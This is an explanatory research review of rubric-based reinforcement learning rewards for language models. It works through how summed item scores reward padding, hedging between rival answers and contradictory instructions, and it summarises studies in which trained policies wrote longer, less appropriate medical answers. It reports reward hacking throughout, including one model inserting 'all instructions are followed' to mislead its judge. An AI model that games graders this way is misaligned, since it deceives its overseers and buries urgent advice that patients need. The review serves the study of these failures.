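# Exhaustive Coverage, Hedging and Contradictory Answers Under Rewards That Count Items

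## How a reward that counts items works, and when extra text pays

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final result with the known one or running the code against tests. Nobody can write such a program for a question about a rash or a lease, so developers have turned to rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, or items, for one prompt, each with a weight. A second language model, the judge, reads the answer and decides which items it satisfies, and the reward is the sum of those items' weights.

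A policy trained with a reward that counts items can raise its score by giving better answers. It can also do so by covering every plausible point, hedging between rival answers, or contradicting itself.

Rubrics have advantages over the older method for open-ended questions, which trains a reward model on human choices between pairs of answers. According to Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, such models tend to rely on surface features like length and formatting, and they need large numbers of comparisons. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that a developer can read a rubric score item by item and choose which qualities earn reward. Rubrics also cover the older practice of checking a result against a known answer, which is equivalent to using a rubric with one item.

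Language models usually write the rubrics too. Gunjal and colleagues gave a model the prompt and a reference answer and had it produce 7 to 20 items, each with a label that they converted to a weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid. They also required that a judge be able to assess each item on its own. The policy normally receives only the user's message, so it has to answer without the list of items. Including a point that matches no item usually doesn't lower the reward.

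### The formula

The standard reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $s_j$ is 1 if the judge ticks the item and 0 if not. With equal weights, the reward is the fraction of items met. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, call this quantity rubric recall, because it measures how much of the desired content an answer contains and ignores the rest of the answer. There are other ways to use a rubric, such as having the judge read the whole list and return one overall grade, but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes the sum or average as the default.

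Some items describe things an answer should not do. Gunjal and colleagues phrased such items positively ("avoids misinformation") and counted them like any other. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, instead subtracts points for them. According to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), items carry between −10 and +10 points, the denominator includes only the positive points, and the final score is clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

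One of their cases concerns a haemophilia patient who keeps bleeding. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and subtracts 10 for failing to send the user to emergency help. The answer mentioned fluids but did not send the user for help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12, which is clipped to 0.

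*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale that gives credit for avoidance. An answer earns the full size of each negative item it doesn't trigger, and the denominator includes the sizes of all the negative items. The haemophilia answer then scores 7 out of 35, or 0.20. On HealthBench, an untrained model averaged 0.212 by subtraction and 0.474 with credit for avoidance. The choice of scale makes little difference to training, because both scales rank the answers to a prompt in the same order. If $P$ is the total of the positive points, $N$ the total size of the negative ones and $u$ the unclipped HealthBench score, the avoidance score is $(Pu + N)/(P + N)$, which is a straight-line rescaling of $u$. The scales differ only when HealthBench scores are clipped at zero, because an answer already below zero can then get worse without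 losing more reward.

### Items about presence and items about absence

The effect of an item on answer length depends more on what the judge must look for than on whether the item's weight is positive or negative. Mahmoud and colleagues divide items into two kinds. An answer meets a presence-based item by containing something, such as a fact, a list of at least three symptoms, advice to consult a doctor, or a certain style. It meets an absence-based item by avoiding something, such as an incorrect statement or an invented eligibility rule. In a sample of 12,956 items from RubricHub, a widely used training collection, presence-based items held 90.2% of the weight and absence-based items 8.6%. A model did the sorting and left about 1% unclassified. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

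An item with a negative weight can still encourage a policy to add text. The haemophilia rubric's −10 item penalises an omission, so a response avoids the penalty by adding a sentence. The item therefore affects the policy as a presence-based item would. Conversely, a positively phrased pitfall is an absence-based item with a positive weight.

Adding text can help an answer meet presence-based items, and it generally doesn't undo those already met, because further sentences do not remove a required fact. Exceptions include items that require a warning to come first or the language to stay plain. An absence-based item starts out satisfied, and added text can only cause the answer to fail it. If a rubric consists almost entirely of presence-based items, the reward therefore rarely falls when the policy writes more.

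### How scores change the policy

Most of the work on rubric rewards uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training on mathematics. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt; Mahmoud and colleagues used 16, each at most 2,000 tokens (word fragments) long. The algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

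$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update makes an answer more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A small additional penalty often keeps the policy close to its starting point.

Because of the division, the absolute size of a reward difference hardly matters. A group that splits evenly between 0.50 and 0.60 gives the same values, +1 and −1, as a group that splits evenly between 0 and 1, so a single extra tick can produce a full-sized update. In the version that scores only finished answers, every token receives the same $A_i$, so the update makes the sentence that earned the tick more likely, along with the four padding sentences around it.

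### An example: a drug before surgery

In an invented case, a patient on a blood-thinning drug has an operation in two weeks and asks whether to keep taking it. The rubric has ten equally weighted items, nine presence-based and one absence-based, which is close to the proportions in RubricHub.

| Item | Kind | Focused answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tells the patient to stop the drug five days before the operation | Presence | Met |
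| 2. Explains that the drug raises the risk of bleeding | Presence | Met |
| 3. Tells the patient to confirm the plan with the surgical team | Presence | Met |
| 4. Explains when patients usually restart | Presence | Met |
| 5. Does not suggest a double dose to make up for missed days | Absence | Met |
| 6. Warns about painkillers that also thin the blood | Presence | Not met |
| 7. Lists signs of a clot | Presence | Not met |
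| 8. Mentions a blood test before the operation | Presence | Not met |
| 9. Advises bringing a list of medicines to the hospital | Presence | Not met |
| 10. Mentions alcohol | Presence | Not met |

A focused answer of four or five sentences meets items 1 to 5 and scores 0.50. Suppose the policy adds five more sentences, each aimed at something a rubric on this subject might include, and each has a 30% chance of meeting one of the remaining items. Each sentence then adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the expected score, so the five together raise it from 0.50 to 0.65.

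The long answer is a safer bet than its average score suggests. If the five chances are independent, the probability that all of them miss is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%, and even then the long answer scores 0.50, the same as the short one. In a GRPO group with eight short and eight long answers, the mean is near 0.575, so every short answer falls below it and a long answer needs only one match to exceed it. Once the policy writes only long answers, the mean rises to about 0.65. Answers with one match then fall below the mean, and the advantage shifts to answers with better guesses or more of them.

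On average, one and a half of the added sentences meet an item and three and a half meet none. Some of the sentences that meet none may still be useful to the patient, but that doesn't change the reward.

### When a sentence pays

The general condition follows from the same arithmetic. Let $p$ be the chance that a sentence turns an unmet item into a met one, $w$ the weight of that item, $W$ the total weight of the rubric, and $c$ whatever the sentence costs in units of reward. Adding the sentence raises the expected reward when

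$$p \cdot \frac{w}{W} > c$$

If the sentence might match several items, the left side becomes a sum over them. The matches need not be independent, because expected values add either way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the expected reward for a whole answer in the same way, as a weighted sum of match probabilities. Each satisfied item adds its share of the total weight, however hard it is to satisfy.

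In the plain formula, $c$ is zero. Ryu and colleagues point out that rubric recall does not penalize redundant, unnecessary or false content unless an item covers it. Adding a sentence with even a 1% chance of matching an item therefore raises the expected reward. Changing the weights alters how much a match adds to the reward, but not this conclusion. Suppose the ten items comprised three essential, four important and three optional ones, with the weights Gunjal and colleagues used. The total weight would be 6.7, and a sentence with a 30% chance of matching would add an expected reward of about 0.045 for an essential item and 0.013 for an optional one, both above zero.

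Repeating a point earns less reward than covering a new one, but it can still help. Each item counts only once, so restating a point the judge has already credited adds nothing. But the first attempt may have missed. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of matching, a second attempt at the same item adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the chance of a match, while a first attempt at a new item adds 0.30.

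An added sentence may lower the reward by breaching an absence-based item. In the surgery example, a 10% chance of suggesting a double dose lowers the expected reward by 0.01, so a sentence with a 30% chance of a match still adds 0.02 overall. With equal weights, adding a sentence stops helping only when a breach is as likely as a match. Developers can also limit length. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) states that rubric rewards "naturally incentivize longer responses" and imposes a hard limit for that reason. Below such a limit, the added length still carries no penalty. At the limit, a new sentence has to replace other text and loses whatever reward that text would have earned, so the policy has a reason to choose among sentences but none to stop early. Developers can also penalize length directly or deduct marks for wrong content. Answers do grow when they do neither.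 The medical policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ended up writing four times as much as the untrained model.

### Three ways to collect more ticks

Exhaustive coverage is the strategy in the surgery example. The policy adds every plausible point to match more items, including painkillers, clots, blood tests, alcohol, and perhaps compression stockings and the history of the drug. The sentences address different items, and all of them may be true. The added points harm the patient by diluting the answer, which still includes the instruction to stop the drug five days before the operation, but among a dozen other remarks.

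Coverage hedging uses several sentences to try to satisfy the same item. Suppose the policy assigns 60% probability to item 1 being "stop five days before", 30% to "keep taking it" and 10% to "halve the dose". If it commits to stopping, its expected reward from item 1 is 0.06. If it writes that some patients stop, some continue and some take a lower dose, and the judge ticks the item for any mention of the right option, it gets the full 0.10. The gain is the item's share times the probability that the policy's best guess is wrong, so hedging adds the most reward where the policy is least certain. Calibrated hedging, by contrast, expresses a degree of confidence while still giving the patient one course of action. For example, an answer might say that stopping is probably right, explain that kidney function could change the advice, and tell the patient to ring the surgeon today.

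A contradictory answer makes claims that cannot all be true. It tells the patient in the opening line to stop the drug five days before the operation, and eight paragraphs later to take it every day through the morning of surgery. A list of what "some patients" do is consistent, but a strict judge could refuse to tick item 1 for it because it doesn't tell the patient what to do. Two flat instructions can satisfy even that judge, because each one commits to an answer. With the probabilities above, the pair is worth 0.09, compared with 0.06 for the better instruction alone. This works only if the judge checks the item against the sentence that fits it and ignores the other. An absence-based item can prevent this, and RubricHub contains at least one that would, since it requires "no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions".

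## Exhaustive coverage and the growth of answers in training

If extra sentences aren't penalized, a policy trained on mostly presence-based items should write longer answers, meet more of those items and do no better on the absence-based ones. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured this throughout training and asked strong judges whether the longer answers were better.

They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it separately on medical questions (12,519 prompts, plus 1,391 for testing) and science questions (19,806 and 2,201), with rubrics from RubricHub. In each field they ran the training twice and changed only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run.

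A panel of three frontier models that took no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. The panel marked answers item by item with the rubric, which exposed marking errors by the training judge. It also compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's without seeing the rubric, which tested the rubric. On about 3,200 items per field that human experts had also marked, the panel's members agreed with the experts about as well as experts in earlier studies agreed with one another. That check did not cover preferences between whole answers.

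### Longer answers, more ticks

With the strong judge, medical answers grew 2.8-fold, from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, and science answers grew 1.6-fold. With the weak judge, medical answers grew 4.1-fold and science answers grew 2.4-fold. The 4.1-fold figure may understate the pressure to write more, because training limited answers to 2,000 tokens. If those answers also started at an average of 2,086 characters, they ended near 8,600, which is roughly what fits in 2,000 tokens.

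An added sentence is more likely to earn a tick from a lenient judge, so faster growth under the weak judge is to be expected. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the leniency by saving a copy of the policy every 25 training steps and examining the items that the training judge newly marked as met for each copy. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of the weak judge's new ticks at the start and 65% by the end. For the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all four runs, they sorted 53,447 wrong ticks by cause. In 36%, the answer met only part of a compound item; in 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied; and in 29%, the answer said something close to the required point. An answer that touches on many topics gives a judge more chances to make each of these mistakes.

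Items wrongly marked as met do not fully explain why answers grew, because they also grew under the strong judge. For that medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues broke the results down by what each item asks for. The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the available weight.

| What the item asks for | Share of rubric weight | Met by untrained model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
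| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| All presence-based items | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Other things to leave out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
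| All absence-based items | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The overall score rose by 13.5 percentage points, almost entirely because of presence-based items. Absence-based items had too little weight to constrain the policy much. If the trained model had failed all of them, it would have lost about 4.4 points, a third of what it gained on presence-based items.

Disclaimers improved the most, and they accounted for more than a fifth of the total gain despite carrying only 8.4% of the weight. Advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical question, so the policy can add it without using any details of the case. Specific statements carry half the weight but improved by only 12.5 points, since the policy has to produce a correct fact that the rubric happens to include.

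The row for false statements shows a weakness of all-or-nothing items. One error fails the item, and additional errors do not reduce the reward further. The untrained model already failed nearly two thirds of these items by weight, so in most cases the policy could add doubtful claims without losing more reward from these items.

In a side experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the untrained model's instructions, and the panel scored its medical answers at 0.75 out of 1. Without the rubric, the untrained model scored 0.25, and training with the weak judge never raised that above 0.38. The model could evidently meet most of the rubric's requirements when it was shown them, which suggests that much of the task is guessing what they are. A policy that can't see the rubric can compensate by including more material in its answers.

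### The same answers without the rubric

The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the medical test prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it did not. The same three models judged the same pairs of answers both times, by majority vote. Of the 432 prompts (out of 500) without ties, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304, and the reverse happened on 8.

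The rubric-free judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, which the policy had not seen in training.

| Quality | Medical test prompts: untrained → trained | HealthBench: untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
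| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The judges gave credit for the added content under completeness, but each of the three models separately rated the answers lower overall.

The judges' instructions account for some of the fall in scores. Judges had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The correctness score depends on the number of wrong claims, with a 5 for one or two, a 3 for three or four, and a 1 for five or more. An answer that doubles in length with the same proportion of errors can therefore score lower. The fall in correctness from 4.85 to 4.00 means that a patient would read more false statements, which matters in medicine, but not that each statement had become less reliable. The relevance scale penalizes padding as well as drifting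 off the question, so the padding that lowered conciseness may also explain part of the fall in relevance.

Overall scores fell less after training with a stronger judge. In medicine, the score fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the science run with the strong judge, which came closest to parity, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

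The effects on HealthBench were smaller. Answers grew 1.7-fold, from 2,067 characters to 3,444, and the overall score fell by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's better balance between presence and absence. That balance may explain some of the difference in scores, but not why the answers grew less, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics. HealthBench's prompts are conversations of a different kind, so the tendency to write more probably carried over only in part.

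The policy's score on HealthBench's own scale rose from 0.212 to 0.308. A developer who looked only at this benchmark, which uses rubrics written by physicians and a different judge from the one used in training, would have concluded that the training clearly worked.

### More claims and more false claims

Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training to find out what the extra length contained. Both the number of claims and the number of incorrect claims rose. Whether this rise went together with meeting more items depended on the method of comparison.

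Pooling all the answers gives a misleading result. In the pooled data, answers that meet more items have no more errors than others, or even fewer, because on hard questions the model both meets fewer items and makes more mistakes. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

Two invented questions show how it happens. On an easy one, the model meets 60% of the items and makes one false claim before training, then meets 80% and makes two false claims after it. On a hard one, it goes from 20% and five false claims to 40% and six. Training adds 20 percentage points and one false claim in both cases. Yet across the four answers, the correlation between items met and false claims is −0.76, because the easy question has higher scores and fewer false claims both before and after training.

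The remedy is to compare each question only with itself. For prompt $i$ at training stage $t$, one subtracts the prompt's own average over all the stages:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_i$$

After this subtraction the correlation in the invented case is +1. In the real data the correlations are weaker but point the same way.

| Within-prompt correlation with | Presence-based items met | Absence-based items met |
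|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | +0.525 | −0.005 |
| Number of claims | +0.439 | +0.004 |
| Number of incorrect claims | +0.204 | −0.078 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.008 | −0.122 |

As the policy met more presence-based items on a question, it wrote longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones, but the proportion of incorrect claims stayed about the same. The pattern was similar but weaker on HealthBench, where the correlation between presence-based items met and incorrect claims was +0.071.

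Mahmoud and colleagues rightly call these results correlational. Subtracting each prompt's average controls for the difficulty of the question but not for how far training has progressed. Length, number of claims and number of satisfied items all rose during training, so they would correlate whether or not one caused another. Showing that the balance of the rubric causes the growth would require changing the balance and training again. The researchers propose this as a next step, along with adding more negative items. They trained only once in each configuration, so they could not measure how much the outcome varies by chance from run to run.

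### Reports from other training runs

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did some of the first work on checklist training. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on user instructions, each paired with a checklist. In initial experiments, the model sometimes gave a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. An overview can touch on every checklist item without doing the work the user asked for. They note that a team had a similar problem in 2023 with reward models that follow written instructions, and dealt with it by adding three fixed instructions.

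Viswanathan and colleagues added one item, at the maximum weight, to every checklist. It required the answer to address the request directly "without excessive or off-topic information" and to match the tone of the context. They did not report answer lengths, but two benchmarks that correct for length or style provide indirect evidence. On AlpacaEval, training raised the model's win rate by 2.7 points, but by only 0.9 after a correction for length. On Arena-Hard, the gain was 3.3 points before a correction for style and 5.6 after it. These results show no consistent sign that the model trained with the extra item won by writing longer answers. The training method also limited how much answers could lengthen, because the model learned from pairs that the original model had written beforehand. Under GRPO, a policy writes new answers at every step and can build on the longest ones.

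In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in the work, the model began inserting remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to get higher scores from the judge. The researchers added two items to every rubric, one asking for a clean response without odd artifacts such as lengthy self-evaluation, and one asking that the last sentence be complete. When they removed these items, the self-praise and overlong answers returned.

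That case is different from exhaustive coverage. He and colleagues normally gave a reward of 1 if the answer met every item and 0 otherwise, so the policy gained nothing from meeting a few more items unless it met them all. When the added text raised the reward, it did so by misleading the judge. A judge the researchers had trained on human markings was harder to mislead this way. Answers can therefore become bloated without a reward that counts items, and a developer who sees answers getting longer needs to read them before deciding on the cause.

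*QUBRIC* (2026) reports measurements closer to those of Mahmoud and colleagues. Answers to its original training questions grew by 56%, from about 14,000 characters to 22,000, and used 114% more hedging language. Two thirds of the items required specific facts. On questions outside the training set, the policy did 91 percentage points better on items about reasoning, which elaboration helps to satisfy, and 30 points worse on items that forbid something. The two kinds of item had similar weights, and the reward on these questions fell. In the medical runs, the items that forbid something had too little weight to cause such a fall, and the score kept rising as the answers grew.

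A length penalty does not stop answers from growing if it starts at too high a token count. The fourfold growth in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* happened even though the reward included a length penalty, which applied only beyond 4,096 tokens and rose to 0.5 at 8,192.

The same pressure applies to the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, if the rubric covers it. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings and scored its reasoning with a rubric. They found that satisfying more items favoured longer reasoning, with a risk of circular or invented steps. They therefore reduced the reward in proportion to the reasoning's length, which then stabilised.

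### Runs in which answers became shorter

Answers can also get shorter under a reward that counts items. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical tasks with GRPO and such a reward, and the average answer shrank from 683 tokens to 364. Quality did not suffer, as measured by HealthBench. The smaller of their two models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.345 on the physicians' rubrics, against 0.278 for the same model trained on a single general instruction.

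Their rubric consists of 29 reusable items distilled from HealthBench. For each prompt, a language model selects the relevant items, about 11 or 12 on average, which all count equally. One item states that the response should not be long, redundant or verbose. When the model selects it, it is worth about a twelfth of the reward, more than most single facts could earn under a typical RubricHub rubric. Another item forbids clinical information that the user did not report.

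The item against verbosity cannot be the main reason the answers got shorter. Yang and colleagues also trained on HealthBench's original rubrics, which do not include this item as a standing rule, and the answers still fell to 425 tokens, which is about four fifths of the whole reduction. Even five general items, on matters such as accuracy and completeness, brought the average down to 601. Something these runs had in common must have favoured shorter answers, and there are several candidates.

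One is the task. Yang and colleagues trained on HealthBench's health-data tasks, such as turning a doctor's remarks into a structured note. In their example, the user describes a child with an ear infection and asks for the visit to be rewritten in a standard format. The untrained model added signs of infection and advice that were not in the user's description, while the trained model wrote a few lines containing only what the user had supplied. The source material in such a task limits what belongs in the answer, so padding soon becomes fabrication, whereas an open question about a disease has no such limit.

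Yang and colleagues also put the judge's rubric into the prompt during training, so the policy did not need to write sentences aimed at 30 possible items when only 12 would count. This fits the side experiment in which an untrained model scored 0.75 once it had the rubric.

Yang and colleagues also started with models from the newer Qwen3 family, whose answers were already longer before training than the 2,086 characters of the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained, so there was more to cut. They also trained much less, using about 30 GPU-hours for training and evaluation together, whereas each main run by Mahmoud and colleagues took 16 processors for a day and a half, or nearly 580 GPU-hours. Light training might explain why answers did not grow, but hardly why they shrank. In the medical run with the strong judge, answers to HealthBench prompts were already 30% longer after 75 steps.

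*Autorubric* (2026) trained a model for 50 steps on instruction-following prompts from the AdvancedIF collection. The average rubric score on the validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while answers to them shortened by a third, from 1,097 tokens to 733. This is only modest evidence of a real shortening, because lengths showed no trend across the training batches and the final version of the model was chosen using those same validation prompts, but the answers certainly did not become much longer. Here too the prompt contained what the judge would check, since the rubric items restate demands in the user's message. In this collection, those demands often include a length or something to leave out.

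Rubrics that explicitly favour brevity seem to help even when the policy cannot see them. The similarly titled but separate *Auto-Rubric* (2025) used rubrics that favour clarity and conciseness to choose between paired answers, and trained a model on the choices. Correcting for style raised this model's win rate on Arena-Hard by 2.8 points, to 57.0%, but lowered the win rate of a model trained on a conventional reward model's choices by 4.8 points.

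None of these comparisons isolates a cause. The runs whose answers got shorter differ from those whose answers got longer in the task, the model, the amount of training and what the policy could see, often all at once. Short answers aren't necessarily honest, either. Yang and colleagues warn that a policy can still rely on stock phrases, pile up disclaimers or favour whatever a judge detects easily. A 364-token answer is long enough for all three.

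## How cheap items buy back a missed decision

When a reward adds up points for separate items, an answer can miss the most important item and make up the points by satisfying several easy ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Maoqi Liu, Junwei He and colleagues call this compensation. They argue it is the main reason rubric-trained medical models get worse, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues pointed to the small weight rubrics put on things to avoid.

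Dilution is a separate harm that occurs when readers have to pick out the content that matters from content that doesn't. It can occur even when nothing important is missing. The same padding that earns points to offset a missing decision can also make a decision harder to find when the answer contains one.

### Why easy items come first

Some items are much harder to satisfy than others, and their weights don't make up for the difference. When the score is a sum over items, the quickest way to raise it is therefore to satisfy the ones that require little thought about the case.

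One rubric from the training data has 32 items worth 233 points. It grades answers to a user who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what the cause could be. Listing concrete urgent warning signs earns 10 points. Stating that the pains followed a car accident, which the user has already said, earns 8, and mentioning whiplash or a strained neck muscle earns 7. An answer that omits the warning signs can therefore more than make up the 10 points with two short sentences.

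This reasoning shows only that the reward provides no particular incentive to get the important decision right. It doesn't prove that a policy will neglect the hard items, because a policy with enough room could earn credit for both easy and hard items.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found some evidence that training on a sum of items does lead a model to neglect harder ones. They replaced the sum with a method from educational testing that estimates an answer's overall quality from which items it meets, taking into account how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. They sorted medical and science items into four bands per field by how often the untrained model missed them. In all six bands of medium or greater difficulty, the policy trained with this method met 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points more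 of the items than one trained on the sum. Its typical answer was also shorter in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, the gain was similar in one of the two easy bands, each condition had a single training run, and on two other models the two methods' overall scores were about equal.

### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on RubricHub's medical rubrics with a plain sum as the reward, and repeated the run with three random seeds. They tested the models on HealthBench, which was not used in training. Their coverage score uses HealthBench's full rubrics, while their appropriateness score uses only 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as referring emergencies with suitable urgency and asking for missing information.

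Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An 8-billion-parameter model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Liu and colleagues repeated the smaller model's runs, saving copies during training, and found that appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

In one test conversation, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." Two of the physicians' criteria apply. The first requires the answer to convey enough urgency without alarm, and to avoid a referral so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care. The second requires the answer either to ask for the facts that decide whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give guidance for each likely situation. The trained policy wrote 10,890 characters without settling whether this baby should go to hospital, and the judge marked both criteria unmet.

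Another case is closer to pure dilution. The answer advises calling 911, but only after 2,165 characters, or more than 300 words, and someone in an emergency may not read that far. A summed score gives the same credit for the advice wherever it appears, unless the item specifies a position, as one did in the haemophilia case.

### Editing answers before any training

Liu and colleagues also measured the incentive directly. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical training prompts, made one kind of edit at a time, and recorded how each edit changed the reward, which ranges from 0 to 100.

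| Edit to the answer | Change in reward under the sum |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that no item asks for | +22.7 |
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Satisfy an item in part | +2.2 |
| Reword the answer without changing its content | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 |
| Name the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Naming a single item raised the score about eight times as much as deleting the key advice lowered it. The drop was even smaller than the change from rewording, which should have made no difference. In a rubric of about 30 items, a typical item is worth three or four points, so an average drop of 0.9 suggests that the deletion usually didn't remove a tick. Either the answer had never received a tick for that advice, or another sentence was enough to keep it.

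The largest gain, 22.7 points, came from material that no item required. Some of it presumably matched items by accident. A lenient judge probably explains part of this gain and part of the gain from naming an item.

### Tests of other causes

A longer answer, a biased judge, too much training, poor weights or bad data could each produce a similar decline. Liu and colleagues tested all five. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with the trained versions averaged over three seeds. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from the starting model during training.

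| Version | Average length in characters | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, new weights | 12,400 | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 12,300 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered only 1.1 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness. Cutting length therefore doesn't restore quality by itself, so relying on a length penalty is risky. Brevity may still matter, because the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and the one policy in the table that kept most of its appropriateness also wrote by far the shortest answers of any trained version.

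That policy had the stronger KL penalty, which kept it so close to the untrained model that it gained only 1.8 points of coverage. With the weaker penalty, the policy lost most of its coverage gain and appropriateness barely changed. No setting preserved the coverage gain while undoing the harm.

Liu and colleagues tripled the weight of critical items, removed formatting and duplicate items from the score, and gave a weight of −1 to items that required needless tests. Appropriateness did not improve, which is less surprising given that critical items made up 13.5% of all items. If all items had started with equal weights, the new weights would have raised the critical items' share of the positive points to about 38%, and the policy could still have earned the remaining 62% from other items.

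The choice of judge affects the size of the decline but not its direction. The main results, including the 28.1-point decline, come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Appropriateness fell from 78.0 to 69.8 when scored by Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, and from 33.7 to 14.4 when scored by GPT-5.6-luna. With estimates this far apart, the exact size of the decline deserves little trust, but all three judges, which come from different developers, gave the answers lower scores.

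To test the data, Liu and colleagues trained the same model to imitate RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six attempts by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, so the data was sound, and even choosing answers by rubric score did no visible harm at this mild strength. The decline appeared when the policy optimised the sum for hundreds of steps. Imitation did hurt performance outside medical conversations, where the 8-billion-parameter version lost 12.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

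### Changing only how the verdicts combine

Gunjal and colleagues had proposed replacing the sum with a single overall score from the judge, to avoid tuning weights by hand. When Liu and colleagues used such a score with the same items, appropriateness ended at 36.7 instead of 26.0, and coverage was also higher, at 34.9. Because the items were the same, gaps in them cannot explain this part of the difference.

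NAVER, a South Korean technology company, saw a related pattern while training a larger medical model. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares item-by-item scoring with a single overall score after 200 training steps. Item-by-item scoring did better on the hard part of HealthBench, 56.19 to 50.50, but its answers were about twice as long. After an adjustment for length, item-by-item scoring got 3.82 and the overall score got 31.94. On HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' conversations, the adjusted results were 44.57 for item-by-item scoring and 53.45 for the overall score. The report suggests that an overall score stops rising once further items no longer change the judge's impression, while a sum keeps rewarding each remaining item. NAVER chose the overall score for its model. Because the adjustment penalises length itself, these results are stronger evidence about padding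 than about missed decisions. NAVER also trained most of its configurations only once.

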